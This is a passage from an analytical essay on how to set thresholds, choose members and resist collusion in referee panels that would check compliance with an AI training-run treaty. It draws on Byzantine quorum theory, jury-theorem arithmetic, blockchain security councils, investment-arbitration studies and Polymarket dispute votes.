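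The effect of a block depends on the default outcome. If a deadlock clears the prover, a guilty prover only needs enough friendly referees to block a verdict.

### Agreeing on what was filed, and when

The bound n ≥ 2f + 1 is enough for the one-step check when the arithmetic is exact, because all seats receive the same committed inputs and no honest seat will sign a wrong product. This argument doesn't apply to the record of the case, because two honest seats can see different things.

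Suppose there are three seats and the threshold is two. The prover answers a question just before the deadline. Its answer reaches the first seat in time, but a network fault delays the third seat's copy. The second seat is captured. It joins the first seat in signing a record that the answer was on time, and joins the third in signing one that the answer was late. Both records have enough signatures, although the two honest seats reported exactly what they saw. The first seat could wait to hear from the third before signing. But it can't tell an honest seat with a bad connection from a captured seat that stays silent, so if it always waits, one captured seat can halt every case.

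To rule out contradictory records, any two groups large enough to sign one must share an honest seat. Two groups of q seats out of n share at least 2q − n seats. That overlap must be larger than the number of captured seats, f, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1. The panel must also be able to proceed when f seats are silent, so q can't be more than n − f. Substituting q = n − f into the first condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. Withstanding one captured seat now takes four seats and a threshold of three, and withstanding two takes seven seats and a threshold of five.

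Computer scientists call such groups Byzantine quorums, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some are traitors. *Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) applies the same overlap rule to Liquid, a network in which a fixed group of companies signs each new block of transactions. With a threshold of five out of eight, two dishonest members can get contradictory blocks signed, and four absent members can stop the network. With six out of eight, it takes four dishonest members to get contradictory blocks signed, but only three absent members to stop the network. The members take turns proposing a block. Each member then announces that it intends to sign, and signs only after enough others have announced the same. A panel of referees could settle its record this way, with a rotating chair proposing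 the list of filings and arrival times.

Arrival times raise the same problem. The panel could take the median of the times its seats report. With 2f + 1 reports, of which at most f are false, the median always lies within the range of the honest ones. But the panel can count on only n − f reports, so n − f must be at least 2f + 1, which again means n ≥ 3f + 1.

Several changes in the assumptions bring the number back down:

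- If messages always arrive within a known time and the seats sign everything they send, 2f + 1 seats are enough. In the example, the answer would have reached both honest seats, and they would have caught the captured seat by comparing its two signatures. Disputes over training runs can last weeks, so a panel could allow days for each message, which would cover most failures short of a deliberate blockade.
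- If every seat has to sign through a tamper-resistant chip that numbers its statements and never uses a number twice, a captured seat can't tell two stories unnoticed. Then 2f + 1 seats are enough even over an unreliable network, but only if the chips work as promised.
- A panel can accept more risk of delay than of contradictory records. To withstand f lying seats but only c silent ones, it needs f + 2c + 1 seats. Five seats with a threshold of four can therefore withstand two liars, although those two could still stall the case by saying nothing.

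### When referees make honest mistakes

A panel can give a false ruling even when no seat is captured, because honest referees make mistakes. Suppose three honest referees choose between two answers, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%) or if all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. Requiring unanimity cuts false rulings to 0.1%, but all three referees are right in only 72.9% of cases, so the remaining 27% end in deadlock.

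| Seats and votes needed | Correct ruling | False ruling | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 10% | none |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | none |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% | none |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.27% | none |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.02% | 2.6% |

A 10% error rate is unrealistically high for multiplying matrices but more plausible for questions of judgement, such as whether a power cut excuses a late filing. The table also overstates the danger of random arithmetic errors, because two referees who make them independently will rarely get the same wrong number.

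The improvement under majority rule is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when an odd number of voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority of a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters lowers the majority's accuracy toward zero.

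Independence means that, once the true answer is fixed, learning that one referee erred doesn't change the probability that another did. Even a small departure from independence makes a panel much less reliable. Suppose each referee is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from a common cause, such as a misleading document that fools everyone. A majority of three is then wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 2.8%. Seven seats reduce this to 5.0%, but adding more cannot bring it below 5%. Requiring unanimity among three also gives a false ruling 5.0% of the time, fifty times as often as with independent errors, because referees who share a mistake agree with each other.

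Honest errors also make captured seats more powerful. By the formula, five seats under majority rule can withstand two captured ones, but only if the other three never err. If each of the three is right 90% of the time, at least one is wrong in 27% of cases, and its vote completes the false majority. One captured seat raises the rate of false rulings from 0.86% to 5.2%. Requiring four votes would cut that to 0.4%, but the captured seat could then cause a deadlock in about a third of cases. A panel that decides questions of judgement therefore needs more seats than the formula gives.

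### Two rivals and a neutral seat

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are trying to find the right answer. In a dispute between rival states, some referees may vote for their own side whatever the evidence.

The simplest panel for the United States and China would give each of them one seat, but its verdicts would not depend on the evidence under either voting rule. If one vote is enough to convict, either state can condemn the other whenever it likes, and if both must agree, either can veto its own conviction.

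Adding a neutral third seat and deciding by majority recreates the single referee that the split was supposed to replace, because the rivals' votes cancel out in every contested case and the neutral seat decides. Giving the rivals more seats changes nothing, as long as each side gets the same number and votes as a bloc. With two seats for each bloc and one neutral seat, a majority nominally requires capturing three seats, but capturing the neutral one is enough, and both rivals know whom to bribe or threaten. The panel is also only as accurate as that one referee, so it errs 10% of the time instead of 0.86%.

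A higher threshold makes things worse. If four of those five seats must agree, a bloc and the neutral seat together have only three votes, so every contested case ends in deadlock.

Suppose each bloc has b seats, k seats are neutral, and a ruling needs q votes. A side that can rely on its own bloc needs q − b more votes, all from neutral seats. In a contested case, the panel therefore works like a smaller panel of k seats with a threshold of q − b. With two seats per bloc, three neutral seats and a threshold of four, a contested case is decided by a two-out-of-three vote among the neutral seats. Capturing one of them no longer decides the case, and the three together err 2.8% of the time. Bloc seats may still be worth having, because they let each rival see the evidence and watch the procedure.

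The neutral referee also has less power if bloc members sometimes vote against their own side. In the earlier panel of two, two and one, suppose a guilty prover's allies each vote to convict in 30% of cases, independently. The challenger's two allies always vote to convict, so a guilty prover escapes only if the neutral referee errs (10%) and both of the prover's allies vote to acquit (49%). The error rate falls from 10% to 4.9%. If the prover's two allies always vote the same way as each other, it falls only to 7%. International judges tend to favour the states that appointed them, so negotiators shouldn't assume that allies will often vote against their own side. Negotiators can make such votes more common by making false votes easy to expose, which is possible when the arithmetic is exact and the disputed inputs are public.

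Other arrangements just move the power elsewhere. If one bloc has more seats than the other, it may reach the threshold alone. If a conviction requires at least one vote from the prover's own bloc, that bloc can again veto convictions.

### Thresholds in blockchain security councils

Blockchain engineers have had to choose thresholds for systems that hold other people's money. A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum and regularly posts the results to Ethereum. A contract on Ethereum holds the users' deposits and pays out according to those results, so a proof system has to check that they are correct. The proof system can be a dispute game much like refereed delegation, a mathematical (zero-knowledge) proof, or a signed statement from a secure chip. Because proof systems can have bugs, many rollups also have a security council whose members can jointly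 overrule or replace the proof system.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* grades rollups by how far their users depend on trusted people. For the middle grade, Stage 1, its current rules require a council of at least eight members with a threshold of 75%. Members should come from different companies and jurisdictions, and their names or pseudonyms must be public. If several signing addresses belong to the same organisation, L2BEAT counts them as one. For the top grade, Stage 2, the council may step in only when an error is visible on the blockchain itself, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

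L2BEAT counts the smallest number of separate organisations that can together reach the threshold, and this count would expose the problem with the two-bloc panel. If each bloc holds two of the five seats, a neutral party holds the fifth, and the threshold is three, the count is only two, because one bloc and the neutral party can reach the threshold together.

L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) and the October 2026 version of L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* describe the rules of several councils:

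| Council | Votes needed | Members who can block by not signing | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 | Token holders elect members for one year |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 | Upgrades also need the Optimism Foundation's signature |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 | Upgrades also need the signature of cLabs; no elections |
| Taiko | 4 of 5 in emergencies, 3 of 5 otherwise | 2 in emergencies, 3 otherwise | The Taiko team appointed the members |

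Stage 1 requires that council members from outside the company running the rollup be able to block a decision. On a council of eight with a threshold of six, that takes three outside members. The crypto exchange Coinbase has one seat on the council of Base, the rollup it runs, and independent organisations and individuals have eleven. On Taiko's council, which is too small for Stage 1, the company Taiko Labs and one of Taiko's co-founders can block an emergency measure by themselves.

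Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, calculates the effect of the 75% threshold. He assumes that each member independently has a 10% chance of failing, and that a member who fails both signs the wrong decision and refuses to sign the right one. Requiring six votes out of eight instead of four out of seven lowers the chance that failing members can force a wrong decision from 0.27% to 0.0023%, but raises the chance that they can block a correct one from 0.27% to 3.8%.

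Rollups can tolerate that because the council is a backup. A blocked council does harm only if the proof system fails too, so the total risk is 3.8% of the proof system's failure rate, plus 0.0023%. Under these assumptions, six out of eight is safer than giving a four-out-of-seven council full control whenever the proof system's failure rate is below about 7%. Removing the council is safer only if that rate is below about 1 in 40,000. Referees in a treaty would usually make the main decision, and then the full 3.8% risk of a block applies. The 75% rule is therefore a better model for a panel that can overturn results attested by chips than for one that decides every case. Buterin also stresses that council members are not really independent, since they might collude or be compromised by the same hack.

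Requiring more referees to agree weakens protection whenever the harmful outcome happens unless they act. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a possible attack on Optimism's system as it stood in June 2024. The Optimism Foundation could have switched to a restricted dispute mode, posted a false result and taken all deposits after seven days, unless ten of the thirteen council members stepped in. Bribing four members to do nothing would have let the attack succeed, and bribing one would have been enough if all thirteen had to agree.

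Councils deal with this by setting different thresholds for different powers. Buterin suggests letting any one member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, which gives the others time to gather signatures. On Optimism, the Foundation can pause the system on its own, but the pause expires after six months and the Foundation can't repeat it without the council's approval. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* discusses a rollup in which three of twelve council members can restart a stalled system, so it stays down only if ten refuse to act. L2BEAT doubts, however, that council members could run the necessary machines in time. A treaty panel could likewise let any one member extend a deadline or order the parties to preserve their records, and require more votes to convict.

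Giving powers different thresholds is safe only if a power with a lower threshold can't achieve the same result as one with a higher threshold. Arbitrum once had two groups with the same twelve members. One could upgrade the system at once with nine signatures, and the other needed only seven but had to wait about two weeks. The nine-signature group was supposed to stop harmful upgrades by the other. But once seven members had agreed on a harmful upgrade, only five were left to object, so the real threshold was seven, according to a text on the governance platform Goverland. A treaty could easily contain the same mistake. If a conviction takes four votes out of five, but three votes are enough to declare a filing late and a late filing loses the case, three votes are enough to convict.

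Most actual interventions on record have been undramatic. The council of the rollup Scroll, where nine of twelve members had to agree, published reports on two emergency fixes. *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025) describes a bug that stopped the proof system from producing proofs and delayed withdrawals. *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) describes a risk that the software that orders transactions and the software that proves them would compute different results. Scroll's team wrote both fixes and the council installed them. The team later decided on its own to dissolve the council, even though part of the council's job was to protect users from the team.

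L2BEAT reports that no attacker has yet taken over a council by stealing members' keys, and that in most councils at least one member seems to check each proposal in some depth. On Scroll's council, reviewers often found errors in the team's instructions for checking an upgrade, and once found a wrongly set permission in an upgrade itself. Careful checking is slow, though, and Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act. L2BEAT has first-hand experience of these councils, so its account is well informed but not independent. Councils mainly review code, and none has had to choose between two governments that each control several of its members.

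L2BEAT observes that on Arbitrum, everyone can see how a member voted, but not whether a member who didn't vote was opposed or unavailable. Among rivals, a captured member who wants to block a ruling would therefore do best not to vote. A panel could stop members from hiding their opposition this way by requiring each of them to vote and give written reasons.

### Combining unlike proof systems

Some rollups split the decision between proof systems instead of people. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025) proposes a two-out-of-three vote between a zero-knowledge proof, a secure chip and a dispute game. He works out the votes from a list of which combinations should be able to decide alone. With a threshold of two votes, he sets three conditions:

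- The zero-knowledge proof and the chip need at least two votes between them, so that they can make a result final at once. The alternatives are too slow.
- The chip and the security council need fewer than two votes between them, because both depend on trust.
- The zero-knowledge proof needs fewer than two votes, because its software still has too many bugs.

The only whole-number solution gives one vote each to the zero-knowledge proof, the chip and the dispute game, and none to the council. If the proof and the chip both approve a result, it is final immediately. If only one approves, the result becomes final after seven days, provided the dispute game supports it.

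The same method works for a panel of states. Suppose each bloc has b seats, there are k neutral seats, and the negotiators want a bloc to be able to convict with the votes of all the neutral members but not with only one. The threshold must then be more than b + 1 votes and at most b + k. If each bloc has two seats and there are three neutral seats, a threshold of four or five works. No threshold meets both conditions if there is only one neutral seat.

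Buterin chose different kinds of system because a single attacker is less likely to find a usable bug in both a zero-knowledge proof and a dispute game than in two zero-knowledge proofs, which often share code. In January 2026, an audit found flaws in code that Optimism and Celo shared. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) describes three places where the software could derive a different history from the real one. Optimism used the software only as a fallback, and no funds were at risk. But on Celo, one of the flaws would have let a malicious insider build a proof on a false starting point, and Celo's security council had to approve a patch.

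Taiko required two proofs, but its rules let both come from the same technology. It accepted four kinds of proof. Two were zero-knowledge proofs, and two were signed statements from Intel's SGX, a hardware technology that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. L2BEAT recorded in June 2026 that the two SGX proofs counted as a valid pair.

On 22 June 2026, an attacker stole about 1.7 million dollars through the SGX route. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) attributes the theft to two failures. Taiko had left a signing key in a public code repository, and the contract that approved SGX programs didn't check whether they were running in a mode that exposes their memory. Together, these failures let the attacker register as a trusted prover and submit forged proofs. The attacker probably didn't need to break a second kind of proof, because BlockSec describes only this route and two SGX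 proofs would have satisfied the two-proof rule.

The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* reports that Taiko stopped producing blocks and told users to withdraw their funds. It posted no new results to Ethereum for seven and a half days. Since 3 August, at least one of the two proofs has had to be a zero-knowledge proof. The threshold is still two out of four, but an attacker can no longer meet it by breaking a single hardware technology. A treaty that collects attestations from several chips could similarly require the chips to come from different makers.

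Base shortens users' wait when its proof systems agree. Its multi-proof system went live on 28 May 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). A secure chip normally provides a proof for each result, and anyone can submit a zero-knowledge proof to support or dispute that result. Base explains in its documentation that either proof alone can make a result final after a long waiting period, while two proofs that agree shorten the wait to as little as one day. If they conflict, the zero-knowledge proof overrides the chip's.

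A panel of referees could apply the same principle without giving any one referee a veto. A unanimous ruling could take effect the next day, while a bare-majority ruling could take effect only after several weeks, during which the losing side could submit new evidence or ask for the check to be repeated on other machines. A captured referee could then delay a correct ruling but could not block it without other referees' help.

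## Who should hold the seats, and what would stop them colluding?

A threshold protects a panel against a fixed number of captured seats. Negotiators therefore need to know how easily someone could capture each candidate, and whether the same pressure would capture several at once.

### What each kind of seat holder can check

States, technical institutes and chip makers can all check a matrix multiplication, but they differ in what else they can check and in who can pressure them.

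| Seat holder | What it can check besides the arithmetic | Whose law and money it depends on | What it could gain from a false ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, through a national laboratory | Filings, against its own intelligence | Its own | A favour from an ally, harm to a rival, or a lenient precedent for its own training runs |
| Technical institute | Unclear wording in a declaration | The law of its host state and grants that often come from there too | Funding, access to chips and data, or reappointment |
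| Chip maker | Whether an odd result comes from a known quirk of its chips | Its home state's law, including export controls, and its customers' money | Sales to the prover, or a ruling that blames a competitor's chip |

A chip maker knows its own hardware best, but the prover may be one of its very large customers, and its home government has leverage over it. Baker and colleagues note that the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, so an American maker needs the US government's goodwill for part of its sales. A panel could hear such a company as an expert witness without giving it a vote.

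An institute can refuse an improper request more easily than a government laboratory can, but national law can limit its freedom to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work.

### Seats that share a patron

A panel could consist of five institutes from Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Brazil, with different owners, budgets and national laws. But Britain, Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States and New Zealand through the Five Eyes arrangement. If an American developer is the prover, Beijing will suspect that Washington can influence three of the five seats, a majority. Washington would be just as suspicious of three institutes whose computing centres a Chinese company had paid for. Such ties may be enough for a state to reject the panel, even though they don't prove that anyone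 would vote falsely.

Shared suppliers create the same problem. Nvidia and AMD compete for customers, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both companies' leading AI chips. Institutes in five countries may all run the same mathematical software.

For security councils, L2BEAT counts how many separate organisations it takes to reach the threshold. Negotiators can do the same for these ties by grouping the seats by intelligence partner and counting the groups needed, then repeating the count for funders, chip manufacturers and software suppliers. The panel is weakest where the count is lowest. In the example, a single intelligence partnership holds enough seats to reach a threshold of three.

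Negotiators can only count the ties they know about. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) studies Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events and a public blockchain records their activity. The records show which addresses acted, but not who owns them. In November 2025, 39 addresses raised 64 disputes, and those addresses could belong to 39 people or far fewer. Members of a treaty panel would at least have names, and the agreement could oblige them to disclose their funders and suppliers, but no state will disclose all of its intelligence ties.

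### How party-appointed arbitrators vote

A foreign investor who believes a government has broken an investment treaty can often take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. The investor appoints one, the government appoints another, and those two usually choose the president. These tribunals resemble a panel of two rivals and a neutral seat, and lawyers have long argued about whether the appointees vote for the side that appointed them.

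In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015), the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg restates the result of his survey of about 150 published awards and decisions. In 34 of them (22%), a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion, always the losing side's appointee. The rate in commercial arbitration is around 8%. Van den Berg suspects that appointees now feel obliged to dissent when their side loses, even over trifles. In one case, Jordan won, but Jordan's appointee wrote separately because he wanted the investors to pay two-thirds of the costs of one phase instead of half.

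Later studies found the same tendency in a weaker form. *A question of impartiality* (Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, 2020) examined 117 dissents and found that arbitrators appointed by the losing party dissented about three times as often as the others. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) followed 472 arbitrators through cases completed by 2022. First dissents by investors' appointees favoured investors 70% of the time, and first dissents by governments' appointees favoured governments 76% of the time. Peinhardt and Miller attribute the difference from van den Berg's figure to the sample or to how they classified opinions. Van den Berg's sample was also small. Even if winners' appointees wrote 8% of all dissents, a sample of 34 would include none of theirs about one time in seventeen.

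None of these counts shows that being appointed changes how anyone votes. A sensible investor appoints someone who already tends to side with investors, and that person will sometimes dissent out of conviction when an investor loses. Van den Berg's critics call this a "shared outlook". He replies that it may explain some dissents but doubts that it explains all. This reply is weak. Selection alone could make nearly every dissent favour the party that appointed the dissenter, since arbitrators have little reason to dissent when the side whose outlook they share wins.

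Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, argue that case records can't settle whether arbitrators favor the party that appointed them, since parties don't choose arbitrators at random. They instead ran an experiment in which arbitration professionals read the same short description of a fictional case and decided how to divide the legal costs. They told some participants, chosen at random, that a particular party had appointed them, and told the rest that they didn't know who had. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, which reports on 266 participants, those with a known appointer were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. Because the assignment was random, selection can't explain the difference. However, the case was fictional, dividing costs leaves a lot of discretion, and the experiment doesn't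 show how such a bias affects the ruling of a whole tribunal.

Arbitrators may also have career reasons to dissent. Peinhardt and Miller found that appointments after an arbitrator's first dissent were 28 percentage points more likely than all other appointments to come from a government, 11 points more likely to come from an investor, and 17 points less likely to be as president. These are correlations, and they show only which role an appointee got, not whether dissenters got more work overall. Still, they fit the idea that arbitrators can show their loyalty to future clients by dissenting. Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay propose a standing court whose judges serve long, non-renewable terms on fixed salaries. A treaty could give institutes their seats on the same conditions.

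Peinhardt and Miller found that 86% of cases ended unanimously, so the loser's appointee usually joined a ruling against the side that appointed them. This is encouraging for treaty negotiators, but a referee whom the other two have already outvoted loses nothing by joining them, and may want to seem collegial. We can't tell from the data how the same referee would have voted if their vote had decided the case.

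In *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, Brower defends party appointments by arguing that a loser who helped choose the tribunal is less likely to reject its ruling. This is a strong argument in disputes between states, since no court can force them to comply. It supports giving each rival a seat, though the neutral members will then decide every contested case.

### A concentrated vote on Polymarket

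When Polymarket's users dispute the outcome of a bet, the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA decide it. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have staked, or deposited as a guarantee. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the safeguards. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens. The designers also intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than anyone could gain by it.

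In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about 7 million dollars in trading volume. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that there was no such agreement when someone proposed the answer "Yes". Another user challenged it, but UMA's token holders voted for "Yes" anyway. ForkLog relays an allegation that one large holder cast five million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. UMA's supporters deny that this was an attack. Malwa (2025) reported for CoinDesk that Polymarket conceded the ruling came too early but let it stand and refused refunds.

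A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so holders of at least another quarter must have chosen "Yes" too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, offers an explanation. The system rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, so a voter who expects a false answer to win does better by supporting it. If a large holder visibly backs the false answer early, others may follow. Sealing the votes doesn't prevent this if the holder announces its choice. At the time of the survey, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes, and the largest thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a ruling by themselves.

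The penalty for incorrect votes also worked against honest voters. Liu and colleagues point out that when a vote is final, the winning answer counts as correct. The holders who had voted against "Yes" therefore stood to lose tokens.

Most disputes on Polymarket are more routine. In 54% of 3,323 UMA votes before June 2026, token holders decided that somebody had proposed an answer too early, according to Liu and colleagues. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 disputed markets to language models with web search. The best model agreed with the token holders on 232. A good average doesn't reassure a state much, because a briber will pick the case where they have the most to gain.

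### Bribes, traded votes and copied answers

To buy a ruling, a briber needs q votes and must offer each panel member more than that member expects to lose by lying. If the panel pays its members for agreeing with the majority, the price can fall to zero. Say each member earns 100 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises 110 to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. By lying, a member then earns 110 instead of 100 if the others tell the truth, and 100 instead of nothing if they lie too. Lying pays better either way, so everyone lies, the false answer wins, and the briber owes nothing. Blockchain developers call this the P + epsilon attack. If members get the same fee however they vote, those who expect the others to lie gain nothing by joining in, so the briber has to pay for votes.

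States are more likely to trade votes than to sell them. One state clears another's developer this year, and the other returns the favour later. No money changes hands, and each false vote looks like an honest disagreement if the case depends on judgement. Suppose a false vote does 1 unit of harm to a state's reputation and a returned favour is worth 4 units. On a standing panel, where both states sit in every case, each gains 3 units from the trade. If a fresh panel of 5 is drawn by lot from 30 candidates for each case, the partner has only a one-in-six chance of sitting in a given future case. The promised favour is then worth 0.67 units on average, which is less than the harm to the state's reputation. A larger pact can make up for this. If twelve of the candidates promise to help each other, they will hold an average of two seats on each panel.

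Referees can also undermine a panel by copying each other. A member can avoid the work of checking by voting the same way as a respected colleague, so three votes may rest on one calculation. If each referee would err 10% of the time, a panel of three in which two copy the third also errs 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote of three independent referees. Money shouldn't be the obstacle to real checking. Liu and colleagues simulated how much a settlement system would have to pay voters to verify the evidence. For 99% of the disputes the system accepted, about $120 was enough under middling assumptions about the cost, and less than $500 was enough under pessimistic ones.

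Paying panel members to check disputes doesn't prove that they did. The panel's administrators could mix in invented disputes with known answers, so that a member who votes without checking will eventually endorse a planted error. This only works if members can't tell the invented disputes from the real ones.

### Sealed votes and signed votes

Sealing votes until everyone has voted makes copying harder. Each referee publishes a hash of its vote, and once all the hashes are in, they all open their votes. The hash has to cover more than the ruling:

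H(case number, seat name, ruling, hash of the computed output, random string)

The random string stops others from guessing the ruling from the hash. The seat's name stops a lazy referee from republishing a colleague's hash as its own, waiting for the colleague to open it, and then repeating the opening. Because the hash also includes the output, a referee has to know the product of the two matrices, not just which party it wants to win.

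Sealing votes doesn't stop referees from agreeing on a false answer beforehand, or a lazy referee from asking a colleague for the output. It doesn't stop bribery either, because a referee can prove its vote to the briber by revealing the random string used to seal it.

If each referee also signs its vote, a false vote can be traced to the referee that cast it. But the signature also lets a briber confirm that it got the vote it paid for, and lets a referee show a patron that it voted loyally, much as dissents seem to signal loyalty in investment arbitration. Some courts avoid this by publishing only the collective decision. Peinhardt and Miller mention the European Court of Justice, which issues no dissenting opinions, and say that scholars attribute this to judges' concerns about reappointment.

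Whether votes should be signed depends on the question. They should be for the one-step check with exact arithmetic, because anyone with the inputs can identify false votes. Outsiders can't recompute whether a power cut excuses a late filing, so signing votes on that question leaves honest referees open to retaliation and does little to help identify dishonest ones.

### Drawing the panel by lot

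Choosing panel members by lottery makes it hard for a briber to know whom to bribe. On a fixed panel of five, bribing three members is enough for a majority. If the agreement names 30 candidates and five are drawn at random for each case, bribing three candidates gives only a 1 in 406 chance that all three are drawn. The briber would have to bribe fifteen candidates to have an even chance of a majority.

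A lottery is much less effective against candidates who are already captured when the draw takes place. Suppose that 12 of the 30 are. There are 142,506 ways to choose five people from 30. In 33,660 of them exactly three are captured, in 8,910 there are four, and in 792 all five. Together that makes 43,362, or 30% of all possible panels. Larger panels do better, as long as most of the candidates are honest:

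| Size of panel | Captured majority if 6 of 30 are captured | If 12 of 30 are | If 18 of 30 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 4% | 30% | 70% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 23% | 77% |
| 15 | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A panel of fifteen reduces the risk to 13%, but then fifteen members see the disputed tensors instead of five. If the panel stays at five and requires four votes, captured members could force a false ruling in only 7% of draws, but they could block a correct one in 68%. Yao and colleagues draw TAO's committee from a pool and assume that most of its members are honest. With a pool like this one, that assumption would fail in almost a third of the draws of five.

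The draw for the panel has to be unpredictable, or a briber can approach the right candidates in advance. It should happen after the parties have narrowed the dispute, and the panel should vote soon afterwards, which is feasible because the check takes minutes.

Neither party can be allowed to run the draw alone. A party that can secretly repeat the draw ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one panel of five with a captured majority, and will announce that one. The two parties can instead number the possible panels from 1 to 142,506 and each choose a number in that range. They add their numbers, and subtract 142,506 if the sum exceeds that. If the United States chooses 100,000 and China chooses 90,000, panel 47,494 hears the case. As long as one of them chooses at random and in secret, every panel is equally likely, whatever the other does. Both must publish a hash of their number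 before either reveals theirs, because otherwise the second to choose could pick the panel.

The party that reveals its number second can still manipulate the draw, because it already knows the resulting panel and can refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes that panel. If the rules then call for a new draw, a party with 12 captured candidates raises its chance of a captured majority from 30% to 52%. The agreement can count a refusal as losing the case, or require both parties to submit their numbers in a form that others can open without their help.

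Van den Berg favours replacing party appointments with a list procedure, in which parties typically strike names they object to from a common list. Combined with a lottery, this helps whichever side knows more. The prover knows which candidates it has captured, whereas the challenger has to guess. Suppose each side strikes six of the 30. The prover strikes six honest candidates, while the challenger strikes four honest ones and only two of the twelve captured ones. Ten of the remaining 18 candidates are then captured, and the chance of a captured majority on a panel of five rises to 62%.

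### Proving a vote false afterwards

Exact arithmetic deters collusion in a way no lottery can, because a referee that signs 44 when the answer is 43 has created lasting evidence against itself. Any member, employee or spy who gets the signed file can prove the fraud, even to people who don't trust them, so colluding referees would have to trust each other indefinitely.

For this to work, somebody has to keep a file containing the opened records, the input tensors, the software version and the signed votes. For questions of procedure, the file also needs the message logs and each referee's written reasons. Later readers can use these to judge a vote, but not to prove it false.

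Liu and colleagues build their settlement system around appeals to a more trusted reviewer. A party that considers a vote wrong posts a bond and takes the case to this reviewer, who can confiscate the deposits of those who voted falsely and use the money to compensate the victims. Rival states have no such reviewer; if they did, they would already have made it the referee. Exact arithmetic partly solves this problem, since any competent laboratory with the file can redo the check.

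A penalty deters a false vote only if the chance of exposure times the loss exceeds the gain. If the gain is 10 and the chance of exposure is one half, the loss must exceed 20. Liu and colleagues apply this to the vote as a whole, requiring that the deposits behind enough votes to control the outcome be worth at least as much as the attacker could gain. If three votes decide a case worth $6 million to a briber, and exposure is certain, each voter must have at least $2 million at stake. A deposit that backs several cases at once must cover their combined gains. It is hard to imagine a deposit large enough to outweigh the strategic value of a frontier model that breaks the treaty.

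Secret inputs make collusion less likely to be exposed, but the agreement could require publishing the file after ten years, when the model is obsolete and its weights are no longer worth protecting. That might deter an institute that expects to still exist then and cares about its reputation, but a government that expects to be out of office by then has less to fear.

Penalties are harder to justify when the question has no single right answer. Wen and colleagues describe a dispute on Polymarket with over 200 million dollars in trading volume. The question was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit by the end of June 2025. He had appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders decided it was not. Traders complained that concentrated power had decided the vote, and UMA's co-founder rejected the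 claims of manipulation. Liu and colleagues leave such cases out of their system because it is unfair to punish voters for a wrong answer when no single answer is right.

Some states may not fear exposure. In the mineral deal case, everyone could see that Ukraine had signed nothing, and the false ruling still stood. A government caught signing a wrong output can blame a faulty machine, and its allies may accept the excuse because they want to. One remedy is to automatically suspend any seat that signs a wrong output, whatever its intent, until it has found and fixed the cause. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would also give the loser time to prove a vote false before the ruling takes effect.

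## What happens when the referees deadlock?

A panel deadlocks when neither ruling gets enough votes. The prover's training run may still be going, or its model may already be in use, so the agreement has to treat the prover as compliant, in breach, or under investigation in the meantime. Each option favors one party, and that party gains from a deadlock.

A panel with an odd number of members that decides by majority can't deadlock over a yes-or-no question if everyone votes. It can deadlock if a member doesn't vote, if members may answer "inconclusive", or if a decision requires more than a simple majority. Rival states will probably insist on a higher threshold, because a simple majority could condemn them over the objections of all their allies.

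### One dispute under three defaults

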